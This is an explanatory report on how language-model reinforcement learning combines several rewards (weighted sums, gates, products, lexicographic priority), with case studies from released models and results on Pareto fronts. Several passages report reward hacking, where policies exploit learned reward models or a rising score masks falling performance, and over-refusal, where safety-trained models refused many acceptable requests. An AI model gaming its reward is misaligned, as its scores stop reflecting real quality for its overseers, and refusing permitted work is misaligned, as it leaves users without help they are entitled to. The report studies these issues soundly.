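# Weighted sums and piecewise rewards: training language models on several objectives at once

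## How several rewards become one number

Multi-objective reinforcement learning trains one language model toward several objectives at once, such as correctness, safety, helpfulness, brevity and a required format. In reinforcement learning, the model writes an answer, a scoring procedure gives it a number, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. The algorithm maximises a single number, so the designer has to decide how to combine the scores for the separate objectives. The usual choice is a weighted sum, which multiplies each score by a fixed weight and adds the results. The main alternative is a piecewise combination, which uses different formulas for different cases, for example depending on whether the answer has passed a safety threshold.

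### The training loop

Reinforcement learning normally comes late in a model's training, after the model has learned to predict text and imitate example answers. In each round, the model writes one or more responses to every prompt in a batch, scoring procedures rate the finished responses, and an update slightly changes the model's parameters before the next round. In *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced the algorithm described below, the prompts came from a set of about 144,000 mathematics questions, and the model wrote 64 responses to each prompt.

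Researchers call the model in this loop the policy. Given a prompt and the text so far, the policy assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so the policy is a probability distribution over responses. Training shifts probability from some responses to others.

Scores come from several kinds of source, and one run can use most of these. In *CONCUR*, Leng, Si and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mixture of mathematics, programming, instruction following and writing. A mathematics response scored 1 if its answer was correct and 0 otherwise. A program's score was the share of unit tests it passed. For instruction following, code checked whether the response met stated criteria. For writing, a second language model judged which items of a rubric (a written list of criteria)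 the text satisfied, and a learned reward model gave another score. Every task also had a length reward, which was full up to a reference length and fell to zero at twice that length.

A reward model is a neural network that predicts which responses people prefer. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard way to train one. People compare two responses to the same prompt, and the network learns scores such that the probability of preferring response y over response z equals σ(score of y − score of z), where σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, which matters when a designer wants to add such a score to another one or compare it with a threshold. Each source of reward has its own weakness. Rule-based checks are precise in their own domain, but a policy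 can exploit loopholes in them. Reward models apply more widely but are the most open to exploitation, and judge models can favour long or flattering answers.

### Why the algorithm needs one number

Training maximises the expected reward, E[R], which is the average reward over the responses the policy would write. For each sampled response, the update computes the parameter change that would make that response more likely and multiplies it by the response's reward. Each response therefore needs a single number as its reward. If a response is correct but far too long, a correctness score would raise its probability and a brevity score would lower it, but the parameters can move in only one direction at a time.

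Even when the objectives are kept separate, something has to settle the trade-off between them. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) writes the problem as a system of N maximisations, one per reward, and notes that in general no single policy solves all of them.

Each response therefore has a reward vector, the list of its scores (r₁, r₂, …, rₙ), one per objective. A scalarisation is any rule that turns this list into one number. *Multi-objective Reinforcement learning from AI Feedback* (2024) adds that the rule should be monotonic, meaning that a higher score on any objective never lowers the total. Some rules in use break this requirement, as an example below shows.

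### The weighted sum

The simplest scalarisation is

R = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

where the weights w are fixed numbers that the designer picks in advance. It is also called linear scalarisation. The ratio of two weights works as an exchange rate. With weight 1 on correctness and 0.5 on brevity, two units of brevity make up for one unit of correctness, and they do so everywhere, for a superb answer and for a useless one.

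*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* calls the weighted sum the dominant practical workaround. With many objectives, designers often do not tune the weights. *STAGE* (2026), a study of training on 15 criteria, includes a baseline that gives each criterion a weight of 1/15. In another of its baselines, a judge model gives one overall grade from 1 to 5 based on all 15 criteria. This also produces a single number, but the trade-off happens inside the judge model, with no explicit weights.

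Weighted sums of rewards, and complaints about them, are older than language models. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) describes how engineers might train a controller for a water reservoir. They set a large penalty for floods, a reward for power and a smaller penalty for unmet irrigation demand, then train the system, look at its behaviour, adjust the numbers and train again. They stop at the first acceptable result, which may be far from the best available one. Doubling the weight on power may not double the power output, because the link between weights and outcomes can be non-linear. The engineers also end up deciding how much flood risk to accept for the sake of irrigation, a decision that in this example belongs to a government.

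### Piecewise combinations

A piecewise rule lets the exchange rate between rewards depend on the case. The primary reward is meant to take priority, and an auxiliary reward is meant only to refine how the model achieves the primary one. The table applies the common forms to three invented responses to a risky question, each with a helpfulness score h and a safety score s between 0 and 1. Safety is the primary reward, and the threshold is 0.5.

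| Rule | Formula | Detailed answer, borderline violation (h = 0.9, s = 0.3) | Partial answer, risky steps left out (h = 0.5, s = 0.9) | Bare refusal (h = 0.2, s = 1.0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | R = 0.5h + 0.5s | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Switch | R = s if s < 0.5, otherwise h | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Gate | R = s + h if s ≥ 0.5, otherwise s | 0.30 | 1.40 | 1.20 |
| Product | R = h × s | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
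| Constraint | maximise E[h] subject to E[s] ≥ c | no score for a single response | no score for a single response | no score for a single response |
| Strict priority | maximise E[s]; among policies that do so, maximise E[h] | ranks last | ranks second | ranks first |

Every rule that scores a single response ranks the partial answer highest, but the order of the other two responses varies. The gate gives the refusal a much higher score than the borderline violation, whereas the switch and the product give it a lower one. Piecewise rewards can therefore behave differently from one another, and a result about gates may not hold for products.

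A piecewise reward switches between scores depending on the case. It can violate monotonicity at the border between cases because the two branches use different scores. A response with h = 0.2 and s = 0.49 earns 0.49, but if its safety score s rises to 0.51, it earns 0.20.

A gate, or conditioned reward, gives the auxiliary reward only when the primary reward has reached a threshold. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) sets the auxiliary reward to zero below the threshold. Leng and colleagues use a softer version that caps a failing response's auxiliary score at its primary score.

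Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) multiply a helpfulness score by a safety score s in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, work that OpenAI incorporated into GPT-5. A severe violation has s = 0, so its reward is 0 however helpful the response is. The product belongs with the piecewise rules, even though it has no separate cases, because the value of extra helpfulness depends on how safe the response already is. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) points out that a product and a gate are equivalent when the primary score can only be 0 or 1. For example, with correctness c and a brevity bonus b, a gate gives 1 + b for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and so does the product c × (1 + b). The two rules give different rewards when the primary score can also take intermediate values.

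A constraint differs from all of these because it applies to the policy's average and not to individual responses. The usual way to enforce it is to maximise h + λ(s − c), where c is the required level of average safety and λ is a multiplier that rises while average safety is below c and falls, but never below zero, while it is above. At any given moment the algorithm is still maximising a weighted sum, but the designer chooses c and training finds the weight λ.

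Under strict priority, which researchers call lexicographic order after the order of words in a dictionary, the second objective only breaks ties in the first. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022) give Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics as an example and argue that there is generally no straightforward way to encode such priorities in a single reward. They also distinguish strict priority from a constraint, which requires the designer to set a level of safety in advance and does not reward exceeding it. Strict priority doesn't require the designer to know that level, but it sacrifices any amount of the second objective for a small gain in the first, unless the designer adds a tolerance.

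Papers often use these names more loosely than they are defined here. *EvoIdeator* (2026), a method for training a model to generate scientific ideas, describes its reward as lexicographic, but its formula is a switch. The reward is based on a checklist of nine yes-or-no items, five of them primary. If an idea meets at least four primary items, the reward counts only the primary items. Otherwise it counts all nine, to give a richer signal early in training. An idea that meets all five primary items therefore earns 5, while an idea that meets three primary items and all four secondary ones earns 7. Meeting one more primary item would cut that second idea's reward to 4.

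### From reward to update

Two further pieces of machinery stand between the combined reward and the change in the model. One is the KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. It charges the policy for moving away from the model it started from, so that training maximises

E[R] − β · KL(policy ‖ starting model)

with β setting the price. Shen and colleagues describe the penalty as the standard bound on reward hacking, in which a policy finds responses that score well without being good. *DeepSeekMath* sets β to 0.04; some later methods drop the term. Where it remains, even a model with one reward is trading two quantities at a fixed rate.

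The other is the advantage, which says how much better a response scored than a baseline. A positive advantage makes the response more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. Older methods train a second network to estimate the baseline. Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, the algorithm from *DeepSeekMath*, saves that expense by comparing several responses to the same prompt:

advantage of response i = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

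Every token in the response receives the same advantage. Suppose the model writes four answers to a mathematics question, each scored 0 or 1 for correctness and 0 or 1 for brevity. The table gives the combined reward, followed by the advantage, under three rules.

| Answer | Equal weights (1 and 1) | Less weight on brevity (1 and 0.5) | Brevity gated on correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and brief | 2 → +1.41 | 1.5 → +1.34 | 2 → +1.51 |
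| Correct but long | 1 → 0 | 1 → +0.45 | 1 → +0.30 |
| Wrong but brief | 1 → 0 | 0.5 → −0.45 | 0 → −0.90 |
| Wrong and long | 0 → −1.41 | 0 → −1.34 | 0 → −0.90 |

With equal weights, a correct long answer and a wrong brief one both receive an advantage of zero, so the update favours neither. Lowering the weight on brevity gives the correct answer a higher advantage than the wrong one, and so does the gate. The lower weight still rewards brief mistakes more than long ones, but the gate gives all mistakes the same reward. If all four answers had earned the same total, every advantage would be zero and the model would learn nothing from the group.

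The exact figures depend on the convention used to compute the standard deviation, as *OR Else* (2026) notes. Shen and colleagues divide the sum of squared deviations by the group size, as the table does. Dividing by the group size minus one would turn 1.41 into 1.22. Liu and colleagues do this in their worked examples, so two responses with rewards 0 and 1 get advantages of −0.71 and +0.71, rather than the −1 and +1 that the table's method would give.

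### What counts as a good trade-off

Judging a combination rule requires a standard that does not depend on weights. The usual one comes from the economist Vilfredo Pareto. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy dominates it, so any policy that does better on one objective does worse on another. The results of all Pareto-optimal policies form the Pareto front.

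For example, four trained models might have these average scores for correctness and brevity: K (0.9, 0.2), L (0.7, 0.6), M (0.4, 0.8) and N (0.6, 0.5). L beats N on both, so N is not on the Pareto front and has the highest weighted sum under no positive weights. K, L and M are on the front, and choosing among them is a matter of preference. Equal weights select L, weights of 0.8 on correctness and 0.2 on brevity select K, and swapping those two weights selects M. Every model on this front can therefore be selected by some choice of weights, but fronts of other shapes can include points that no weights would select.

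A developer who releases a single model needs only one point on the front. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) similarly notes that computing the whole front is often unnecessary, because what matters is how the user values the outcomes. The front still helps to distinguish two kinds of disappointing model. A model such as M may not match what the developer wanted, in which case different weights would help. A model such as N could have been better on every objective, and the problem may be the training rather than the preferences.

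### Two meanings of "staged"

Writers use "staged" in two ways. It can mean a piecewise rule, which treats responses differently within one training run, as when a gate withholds the brevity bonus from wrong answers. It can also mean a schedule, in which the model trains on some objectives first and on others later. *STAGE* introduces its objectives on a schedule. Another example is the reasoning model QwQ, whose training combined answer checks for mathematics and code with general reward models and rule-based checks in later stages of reinforcement learning, according to Shen and colleagues. This report calls the rule "piecewise" and the schedule "training on objectives one after another".

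The distinction between a schedule and a gate matters when reading experiments, because a schedule can use a plain weighted sum at every stage, and a gate can stay the same throughout training. Strict priority among objectives can be implemented with or without a schedule. Skalse and colleagues note that one could optimise the objectives in turn, holding the earlier ones in place, but their algorithm updates all of them together at different speeds because optimising them in turn may be slow.

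A weighted sum can fail in two ways. The policy with the highest weighted sum may not be the one the designer wanted, or it may be the right policy but training never reaches it. A piecewise rule, such as a gate, might fix one of these problems but not the other, so we need evidence of which one occurred.

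## How released models have combined their rewards

Technical reports from AI companies are the most direct record of how developers combine rewards. They describe recipes that produced a usable model, but they are weaker evidence about the combination rule itself, because they rarely compare two training runs that differ only in that rule. Developers have tended to use a weighted sum when the main reward is a check for correct answers, while most have used a switch, a product or a gate for safety.

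### Adding small terms to a correctness reward

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two reasoning models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. DeepSeek trained the first, R1-Zero, on an equally weighted sum of an accuracy reward for a correct answer and a format reward for putting its reasoning between the required markers. It used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had seen policies exploit them in large-scale training.

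If correctness and format are each scored 0 or 1 and weighted equally, a wrong answer in the right format gets the same reward as a correct answer in the wrong format. This stops being a problem once the model has learned the format. DeepSeek sampled 16 responses per question, and if all 16 are well formatted, they receive the same format bonus. That bonus cancels out when GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, so only correctness affects the advantages.

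R1-Zero sometimes mixed English and Chinese in its chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. DeepSeek therefore added a language-consistency reward when training the second model, R1. The reward equals the share of words in the chain of thought that belong to the target language. DeepSeek tested it on a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model, whose reasoning became steadily more mixed without the reward but stayed consistent with it. The reward left mathematics results about the same and made coding results slightly worse. DeepSeek used it anyway to make the reasoning easier to read. The test only compared training with and without the reward, so it doesn't show whether a smaller weight or a gate would have prevented the drop in coding results.

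Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1*, a technical report from 2026 on a reasoning model of the same name, gives a similar formula with explicit weights:

R = task reward + 0.5 × language reward − 0.25 × length penalty

The language reward starts at 1 and drops by 0.005 for every non-English word in the chain of thought, so it reaches 0 at 200 such words. Microsoft AI added it for stability, because mixed-language reasoning tended to appear alongside a growing mismatch between the probabilities computed in training and those used to generate responses.

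The length penalty is the response's length as a fraction of the maximum, multiplied by the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed and by a weight of 0.25. A response that fills half the allowed length loses 0.1 on a problem that the model solves 80% of the time, but only about 0.01 on one that it solves 10% of the time. The model can therefore reason at length on hard problems with little penalty. Microsoft AI raised the maximum length in stages from about 8,000 tokens to 128,000, which weakened the penalty even though the weight stayed the same. At a limit of 64,000, the same response loses an eighth of what it would have lost at 8,000. Microsoft AI dropped the penalty at the last stage.

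These weights are small enough that a correct answer always earns more than a wrong one. On a mathematics problem, the task reward is 1 or 0. Microsoft AI trained only on problems with success rates between 10% and 80%, so the length penalty can subtract at most 0.2. The worst correct answer therefore earns 0.8 and the best wrong one just under 0.5. A weighted sum can give one objective priority over the others if each step in its reward is larger than all the auxiliary rewards combined. DeepSeek's sum does not guarantee this. If its three rewards all range from 0 to 1, a wrong answer with perfect format and consistent language earns 2, while a correct answer with neither earns 1.

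As in the earlier example with less weight on brevity, though, a short mistake still earns more than a long one.

### Choosing one score for each prompt

Safety is harder to add in this way. A mathematics answer is right or wrong, but the scores for safety and helpfulness usually both come from learned models, and on a risky prompt the most detailed answer may be both the most helpful and the most dangerous. Llama 2, which Meta released in 2023, is an early example of a piecewise solution. Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *LLAMA 2*, trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model can struggle to judge both well. They also tagged the prompts that might draw an unsafe response. With a helpfulness score h and a safety score s, both between 0 and 1, the reward was

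- R = s, if the prompt was tagged or s was below 0.15
- R = h, otherwise.

Touvron and colleagues then applied the logit function, ln(R / (1 − R)), which mapped the scores from the range between 0 and 1 to the whole number line, and whitened the results to give them a standard mean and spread. They found that this made training more stable and kept the reward in balance with the KL penalty.

On Meta's safety test set, 89% of the responses that scored below the 0.15 threshold were unsafe (precision), but only 55% of the unsafe responses scored below it (recall). On an untagged prompt, an unsafe response that scores above the threshold receives its full helpfulness score. Precision was probably lower in use, because Meta's safety annotators concentrated on adversarial prompts. The threshold matters only on untagged prompts, where unsafe responses are presumably rarer, so safe responses would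 make up a larger share of those below it.

Like the switch in the previous section, the formula can give a safer response a lower reward. If two responses to an untagged prompt both have a helpfulness score of 0.05, one with a safety score of 0.14 earns 0.14, while one with a safety score of 0.30 earns only 0.05. Applying the logit and whitening doesn't remove this reversal, because both preserve the order of the scores (the logits are about −1.8 and −2.9). The reversal can happen only when helpfulness is below 0.15, so it affects the ranking of bad answers. For a response with a helpfulness score of 0.6, passing the safety threshold raises the reward, as Meta intended.

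The helpfulness score isn't used for tagged prompts, so a bare refusal with a safety score of 0.99 gets a higher reward than a useful and acceptable answer with 0.95. Meta reduced this problem slightly by including about 10% helpfulness data when it trained the safety reward model, which made that model better at choosing between two safe responses.

Touvron and colleagues do not compare their rule with a weighted sum, so Llama 2's success is not evidence that their rule was better. The rule was also only one part of the training. Meta describes the rule for a reinforcement learning phase added in the last rounds. In earlier rounds, the model wrote several answers to each prompt and then learned to imitate the highest-scoring one.

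DeepSeek later made a similar choice for general prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* writes its overall reward as a sum, but it assigns every general prompt to either a safety dataset or a helpfulness dataset. The prompt therefore determines which of the two scores the response receives, along with the format and language terms. DeepSeek also ran into reward hacking with the helpfulness score. In one run, the reward kept rising while the model's performance on programming contests fell. Changing how the rewards were combined would not have corrected the faulty score.

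### Fitting the weights of a sum

At OpenAI, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, kept the sum but stopped setting its weights by hand. They started with a reward model that had learned only about helpfulness. A separate language model then graded each response against short yes-or-no statements, such as whether it contained an apology, judgmental language or forbidden content. The total reward was

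R = reward model score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

where most of the features φ are the grader's probabilities that the statements are true. The rest are probabilities that the response belongs to broader classes, such as "ideal" or "disallowed". The set of features depends on the request: 20 for requests that the model should refuse outright, 23 for those that call for a gentler refusal, such as messages about self-harm, and 18 for those it should answer.

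To fit the weights, Mu and colleagues generated four responses of known quality for each of about 6,700 prompts. For a request to refuse, these might be an ideal refusal, two flawed refusals and an answer with the forbidden content. They then tried to find weights that give the better response in each pair a total reward at least 1 higher than the worse one. If the reward model scores the forbidden answer 3 and the ideal refusal 1, the rule-based part must favour the refusal by at least 3. If the reward model scores them equally, a difference of 1 is enough. The right weights therefore depend on the reward model. The fit takes a few minutes on a laptop, and the designer can check the resulting rankings before any reinforcement learning.

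The model trained with rule-based rewards was compared mainly with one whose safety training used human ratings, blended into a single reward model. In a human evaluation on 353 prompts, the model trained with human ratings gave no unsafe answers but refused about 15% of the requests it should have answered. The model trained with rule-based rewards avoided unsafe content in about 97% of its responses and answered about 97% of acceptable requests. An earlier version of the human-rated model had refused every acceptable request in the evaluation, because only a third of the acceptable prompts in its ratings data came with a refusal marked as a bad response. This gap caused the refusals even though safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data. When one learned score covers several objectives, the designer cannot directly see how it trades one off against another and may notice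 a bad trade-off only after training.

Smaller experiments in the paper's appendix, which used a mid-sized model and automatic grading, are more useful for understanding combination rules.

| Reward on safety-related prompts | No unsafe content | Acceptable requests answered | Refusals in ideal style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum with fitted weights | 94.5% | 93.7% | 76.7% |
| Sum with hand-set weights | 96.2% | 90.3% | 2.9% |
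| Sum with hand-set weights, times 10 | 98.6% | 87.7% | 67.5% |
| Rule-based score alone | 94.1% | 91.3% | 74.4% |

(The appendix appears to swap the headings of the first two result columns. The order here agrees with the paper's main text.)

Larger hand-set weights made the model safer but more prone to refuse, and none of the three sums did better than another on both measures. Fitting the weights improved the style of refusals. With the smaller hand-set weights, almost no refusals met the style standard, although that model was safer than the one with fitted weights.

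The last row is the closest these reports come to directly testing a sum against a switch like Llama 2's. The model in that row was trained on only the rule-based score for safety-related prompts and only the reward model's score for all others. It was about as safe as the model trained on the sum, but answered 2.4 percentage points fewer acceptable requests. This is weak evidence for the sum, because each figure has a standard error of 1.1 to 1.3 points. The switch also had an advantage that Llama 2's lacked, because its rule-based score penalises refusals of acceptable requests.

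Some of the improvement in safety came from the training data rather than the reward. A model trained with the helpfulness reward model alone avoided unsafe content in 84.9% of cases. When Mu and colleagues added safety prompts and example answers to its training but left out the rule-based rewards, that rose to 89.2%, nearly half of the way to 94.5%.

### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

For GPT-5, OpenAI used the product rule described earlier, R = h × s. The table compares this rule with a plain average on five invented responses to a risky request.

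| Response | h | s | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer with dangerous detail | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Vague answer, nearly safe | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| Bare refusal | 0.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Refusal with useful alternatives | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| Full answer with a minor violation | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The average ranks the dangerous answer above the vague one, and the product reverses them. A weighted sum would also reverse them if the weight on safety were more than about 0.53. The product differs in that it gives a bare refusal zero, the same score as the dangerous answer. A weighted sum can break that tie by putting more weight on safety, but reweighting the product by raising each score to a power cannot, because zero to any positive power is still zero. The model would therefore learn nothing about which was worse from a group made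 up only of bare refusals and severe violations.

Yuan and colleagues avoid this by changing what counts as helpful. Their helpfulness model gives credit for directly doing what the user asked and for indirect help, such as a clear explanation of a refusal or a safe alternative. A model that cannot safely answer a request can therefore still earn a good reward, as in the fourth row of the table, and training encourages it to do more than refuse.

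The product does not give safety strict priority. In the last row, a full answer with a minor violation scores higher than a completely safe response that is half as helpful. Yuan and colleagues describe the aim as helpfulness within the limits of the safety policy, but under this formula a response can make up for a borderline violation by being more helpful. How often this happens depends on how steeply the safety score falls for small violations.

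OpenAI tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to its o4-mini, with the same architecture, amount of safety training and other data. One version learned when to refuse, and the other learned safe-completion, OpenAI's name for answering as fully as its policy allows. An automatic grader assessed both on about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, with four responses to each prompt. Safe-completion improved safety on dual-use prompts, where the same information could serve legitimate or harmful ends, and left it about the same on other prompts. Among the responses graded safe, helpfulness rose slightly on harmless and dual-use prompts and by more than one point on a four-point scale on malicious ones. That large rise is partly a result of the scale, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and gives higher marks to safety advice and alternatives, which the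 new reward also encourages.

Human reviewers reached a similar verdict on 2,000 of the prompts, all about illicit behaviour. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's responses as safe or borderline safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model, and clearly unsafe responses fell by a third. In direct comparisons, they found the safe-completion model more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model 30% of the time, and rated the rest as ties. These reviewers did not see OpenAI's policy, so their ratings are a more independent check than the automatic grader's.

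The experiment supports safe-completion as a whole, but it doesn't show that multiplying the helpfulness and safety scores was what helped. The refusal-trained model's reward depended on whether it had correctly refused, not on a weighted sum of the two scores. Safe-completion also used different example answers, a safety score graded by severity and credit for indirect help, any of which could explain the gain. To isolate the effect of multiplying, OpenAI would have needed to train a third model on a weighted sum of the same two scores.

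### Gates and priorities in one recipe

The task reward in Microsoft AI's formula depends on the type of prompt. For safety prompts, one judge model decides whether the response complies with the company's policy. If it does not, the response gets the minimum reward. Otherwise, the reward is a weighted mixture of further scores, including the response's style, its general quality and whether it engaged with the request to the right degree.

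Microsoft AI argues that "a simple weighted average is insufficient" here because responses that break the policy can still earn positive rewards. In an audit, the general reward model, which rates quality from 1 to 5, gave 87.8% of such responses at least a 3. This is good evidence that the reward model cannot replace a safety judge, but it does not rule out a weighted sum that includes a safety judge's score. Because Microsoft AI trains with a version of GRPO, a positive reward for a violation does no harm if the safe responses in the group score higher. A large enough weight on compliance would ensure that they do.

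The two solutions would still train the model differently. The table shows an example with four responses, two of which break the policy. Quality scores are between 0 and 1, and the minimum reward is 0. The table gives each response's reward and then its advantage.

| Response | Gate | Quality + 2 × compliance |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant, quality 0.8 | 0.8 → +1.61 | 2.8 → +1.20 |
| Compliant, quality 0.3 | 0.3 → +0.08 | 2.3 → +0.72 |
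| Violation, quality 0.9 | 0 → −0.84 | 0.9 → −0.62 |
| Violation, quality 0.2 | 0 → −0.84 | 0.2 → −1.29 |

Both rules rank the compliant responses first. The sum penalizes the well-written violation less than the clumsy one, which is undesirable if better writing makes a harmful answer more useful. The gate gives both violations the same reward, but it barely encourages the mediocre compliant response, whose reward is not far above the minimum. A designer could correct this by adding a fixed bonus for compliance to the gate.

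Microsoft AI's product announcement, *Introducing MAI Thinking 1*, describes the design differently from the technical report. In the announcement, a single reward treats unsafe answers and needless refusals as defects and combines them according to the severity of the potential harm. In the technical report, the gate depends on a yes-or-no verdict, and severity enters through the engagement score, which penalises compliance with severe requests as well as needless refusals. A violation reduces the whole reward to the minimum, while a needless refusal that breaks no policy lowers only one part of the mixture. Because all violations receive the same minimum, the gate gives the model no incentive to replace a severe violation with a minor one. Multiplying the scores, as OpenAI does, provides that incentive because its safety score can take intermediate values.

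For instruction following, Microsoft AI uses a form of strict priority. The primary reward measures whether the response obeyed the instructions, and a general quality score counts only if all the responses in a group tie on the primary reward. The two scores therefore don't need a common scale. However, groups in this recipe usually have 128 responses, and if even one does better or worse than the rest on the instructions, the quality score is ignored for the whole group. As a result, the quality score has the most influence on prompts where the model follows the instructions every time or never does.

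Microsoft AI's reward for factual questions could not be a weighted sum of a correctness score and a confidence score. A judge model assesses whether an answer is correct and whether it is confident. Confident correct answers earn the most and hesitant correct ones somewhat less. Declining to answer is neutral, and confident errors get the largest penalty. Confidence thus raises the reward for a correct answer and lowers it for a wrong one, whereas in a weighted sum of the two scores it would change both rewards in the same direction. Microsoft AI does call its rule a weighted sum, but the weights apply to five categories of answer, not to the two separate scores. A designer could instead define a new objective, such as confidence that matches accuracy, and give that a weight. Whether a weighted sum is adequate can therefore depend on how the designer divides the desired behaviour into objectives.

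## Mathematical results on which trade-offs a weighted sum can reach

When the choice is between single responses, no weights make a weighted sum select a Pareto-optimal response that lies in a dent in the Pareto front. This is the standard mathematical objection to weighted sums, but it mostly does not apply to a model's average scores, because a model can vary its responses.

### A compromise that no weights select

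Suppose a model can respond to a risky question in three ways, each with a score for helpfulness and a score for safety:

- a full answer with dangerous detail: (1, 0)
- a bare refusal: (0, 1)
- a partial answer: (0.4, 0.4)

None of the three answers dominates another, so all are Pareto-optimal. With weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on safety, their totals are w, 1 − w and 0.4. Either w or 1 − w is always at least 0.5, so the partial answer never has the highest total. On a graph of the two scores, it lies below the straight line between the other two, forming the dent. *A Closer Look at Drawbacks of Minimizing Weighted Sums of Objectives* (Das and Dennis, 1997) uses a geometrical argument to explain why a weighted sum finds points on every part of a front only if the front has no dents.

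### Why randomising fills the dent

A policy can give different responses to the same prompt. If it gives the full answer half the time and refuses the other half, its average scores are (0.5, 0.5), which beats the partial answer on both objectives. A policy that always gives the partial answer is therefore not Pareto-optimal when we judge policies by their average scores. The front of average scores is the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), so it has no dent.

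The same argument works in general. If two policies have average scores u and v, then following the first with probability p and the second otherwise gives an average of pu + (1 − p)v. The set of achievable averages therefore contains the straight line between any two of its points, which makes it convex. For any Pareto-optimal average, the set of points that are better on every objective is also convex, and it contains no achievable average. A straight line can always separate two convex sets that don't overlap (with more than two objectives, a plane does the same). The slope of that line gives weights under which no achievable average has a higher total than the Pareto-optimal one. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, 2026) sets out this proof.

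Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) show in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy if all randomised policies are allowed, but can miss some if each policy must be deterministic. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) reached a similar result for randomised policies in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. They note that for more than a decade researchers had believed the set of achievable averages had an irregular shape, and had criticised weighted sums for missing parts of the Pareto front.

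Training also averages over many prompts, which has much the same effect as randomising. If a deterministic model fully answers half of a large set of similar risky questions and refuses the rest, its average scores are also about (0.5, 0.5).

However, a weighted sum can "reach" a mixture of the full answer and the refusal only in the sense that the mixture ties for the best total. With equal weights, the full answer, the refusal and every mixture of the two total 0.5, so the weights do not determine which mixture training will produce. With a weight of 0.51 on helpfulness, the best policy always gives the full answer, and with 0.49 it always refuses. *Folklore in Multi-Objective Optimisation* (2026) states more generally that the corners of the front are the only points that are the unique best choice for some weights. Lu and colleagues add that almost all weights lead to a corner, and that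 even the exact weights for a straight stretch would produce an arbitrary point on it.

Qiu and colleagues therefore prefer Tchebycheff scalarisation, which minimises the largest weighted shortfall from the best achievable score on each objective. In the example, the best achievable score is 1 on each objective. With equal weights, the method selects the half-and-half policy because it falls short by 0.5 on each, while any other mixture falls further short on one of them. Other weights select other mixtures, which gives the designer more control over the averages, but the method still never selects the partial answer.

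### Where real models break the assumptions

The convexity argument assumes that the policy can give any response any probability, separately for each prompt. But a language model uses one set of parameters for all prompts, so training it to answer one question in more detail can change its answers to others. *Finite-Time Convergence and Sample Complexity of Actor-Critic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats each objective as a function of the same parameters, and these functions are typically not convex.

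Averaging the parameters of two models is also different from mixing their responses. In *SURF*, Jiang, Huang and Chen (2026) trained a small language model to summarise Reddit posts, with one reward model for summary quality and another for factual accuracy. They compared merging the parameters of models from the two ends of the front with training separate models on weighted sums. The merged models had a hypervolume (the area of the score graph that a set of results dominates) of 0.75, compared with 3.76 for the models trained on evenly spaced weights.

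The averages that a real model can achieve may therefore form a front with dents. A developer could fill them by sending each prompt at random to one of two models, but would then have to maintain both. The mathematical results don't determine the size of the dents for a large language model.

A further assumption is that training finds the best policy. When the objectives are non-convex, algorithms are often designed to find something weaker. Hairi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Pareto-Stationarity Exploration in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, look for Pareto-stationary policies, for which no small change in the parameters improves every objective at once. Such a policy can still be worse on every objective than a policy with very different parameters. Replacing the weighted sum with a gate would not necessarily help, because training on the gate can also stop short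 of the best policy.

Grand-Clément describes another exception. If the objectives concern environments that react differently to the same action, policies without memory can produce a non-convex front. Policies that use the whole history restore convexity, so this exception matters less for language models, which condition each token on the text so far.

### Averages and single responses

The convexity argument is about averages, but a user receives a single response. Under the half-and-half policy, every response fails one objective completely, because it gives either dangerous detail or a bare refusal. A developer might well prefer a model that always gives the partial answer, even though its averages are lower.

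A designer can apply a scalarisation to the policy's average scores, or apply it to each response's scores and then average the results. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Nonlinear Preferences* (Peng, Tian and Fain, 2023) studies the second quantity, the expected scalarised return. The two quantities are equal for a weighted sum but can differ for a product.

| Policy | Weighted sum, equal weights | Product of the average scores | Average of each response's product |
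|---|---|---|---|
| Always the full answer | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Full answer or refusal, half and half | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always the partial answer | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

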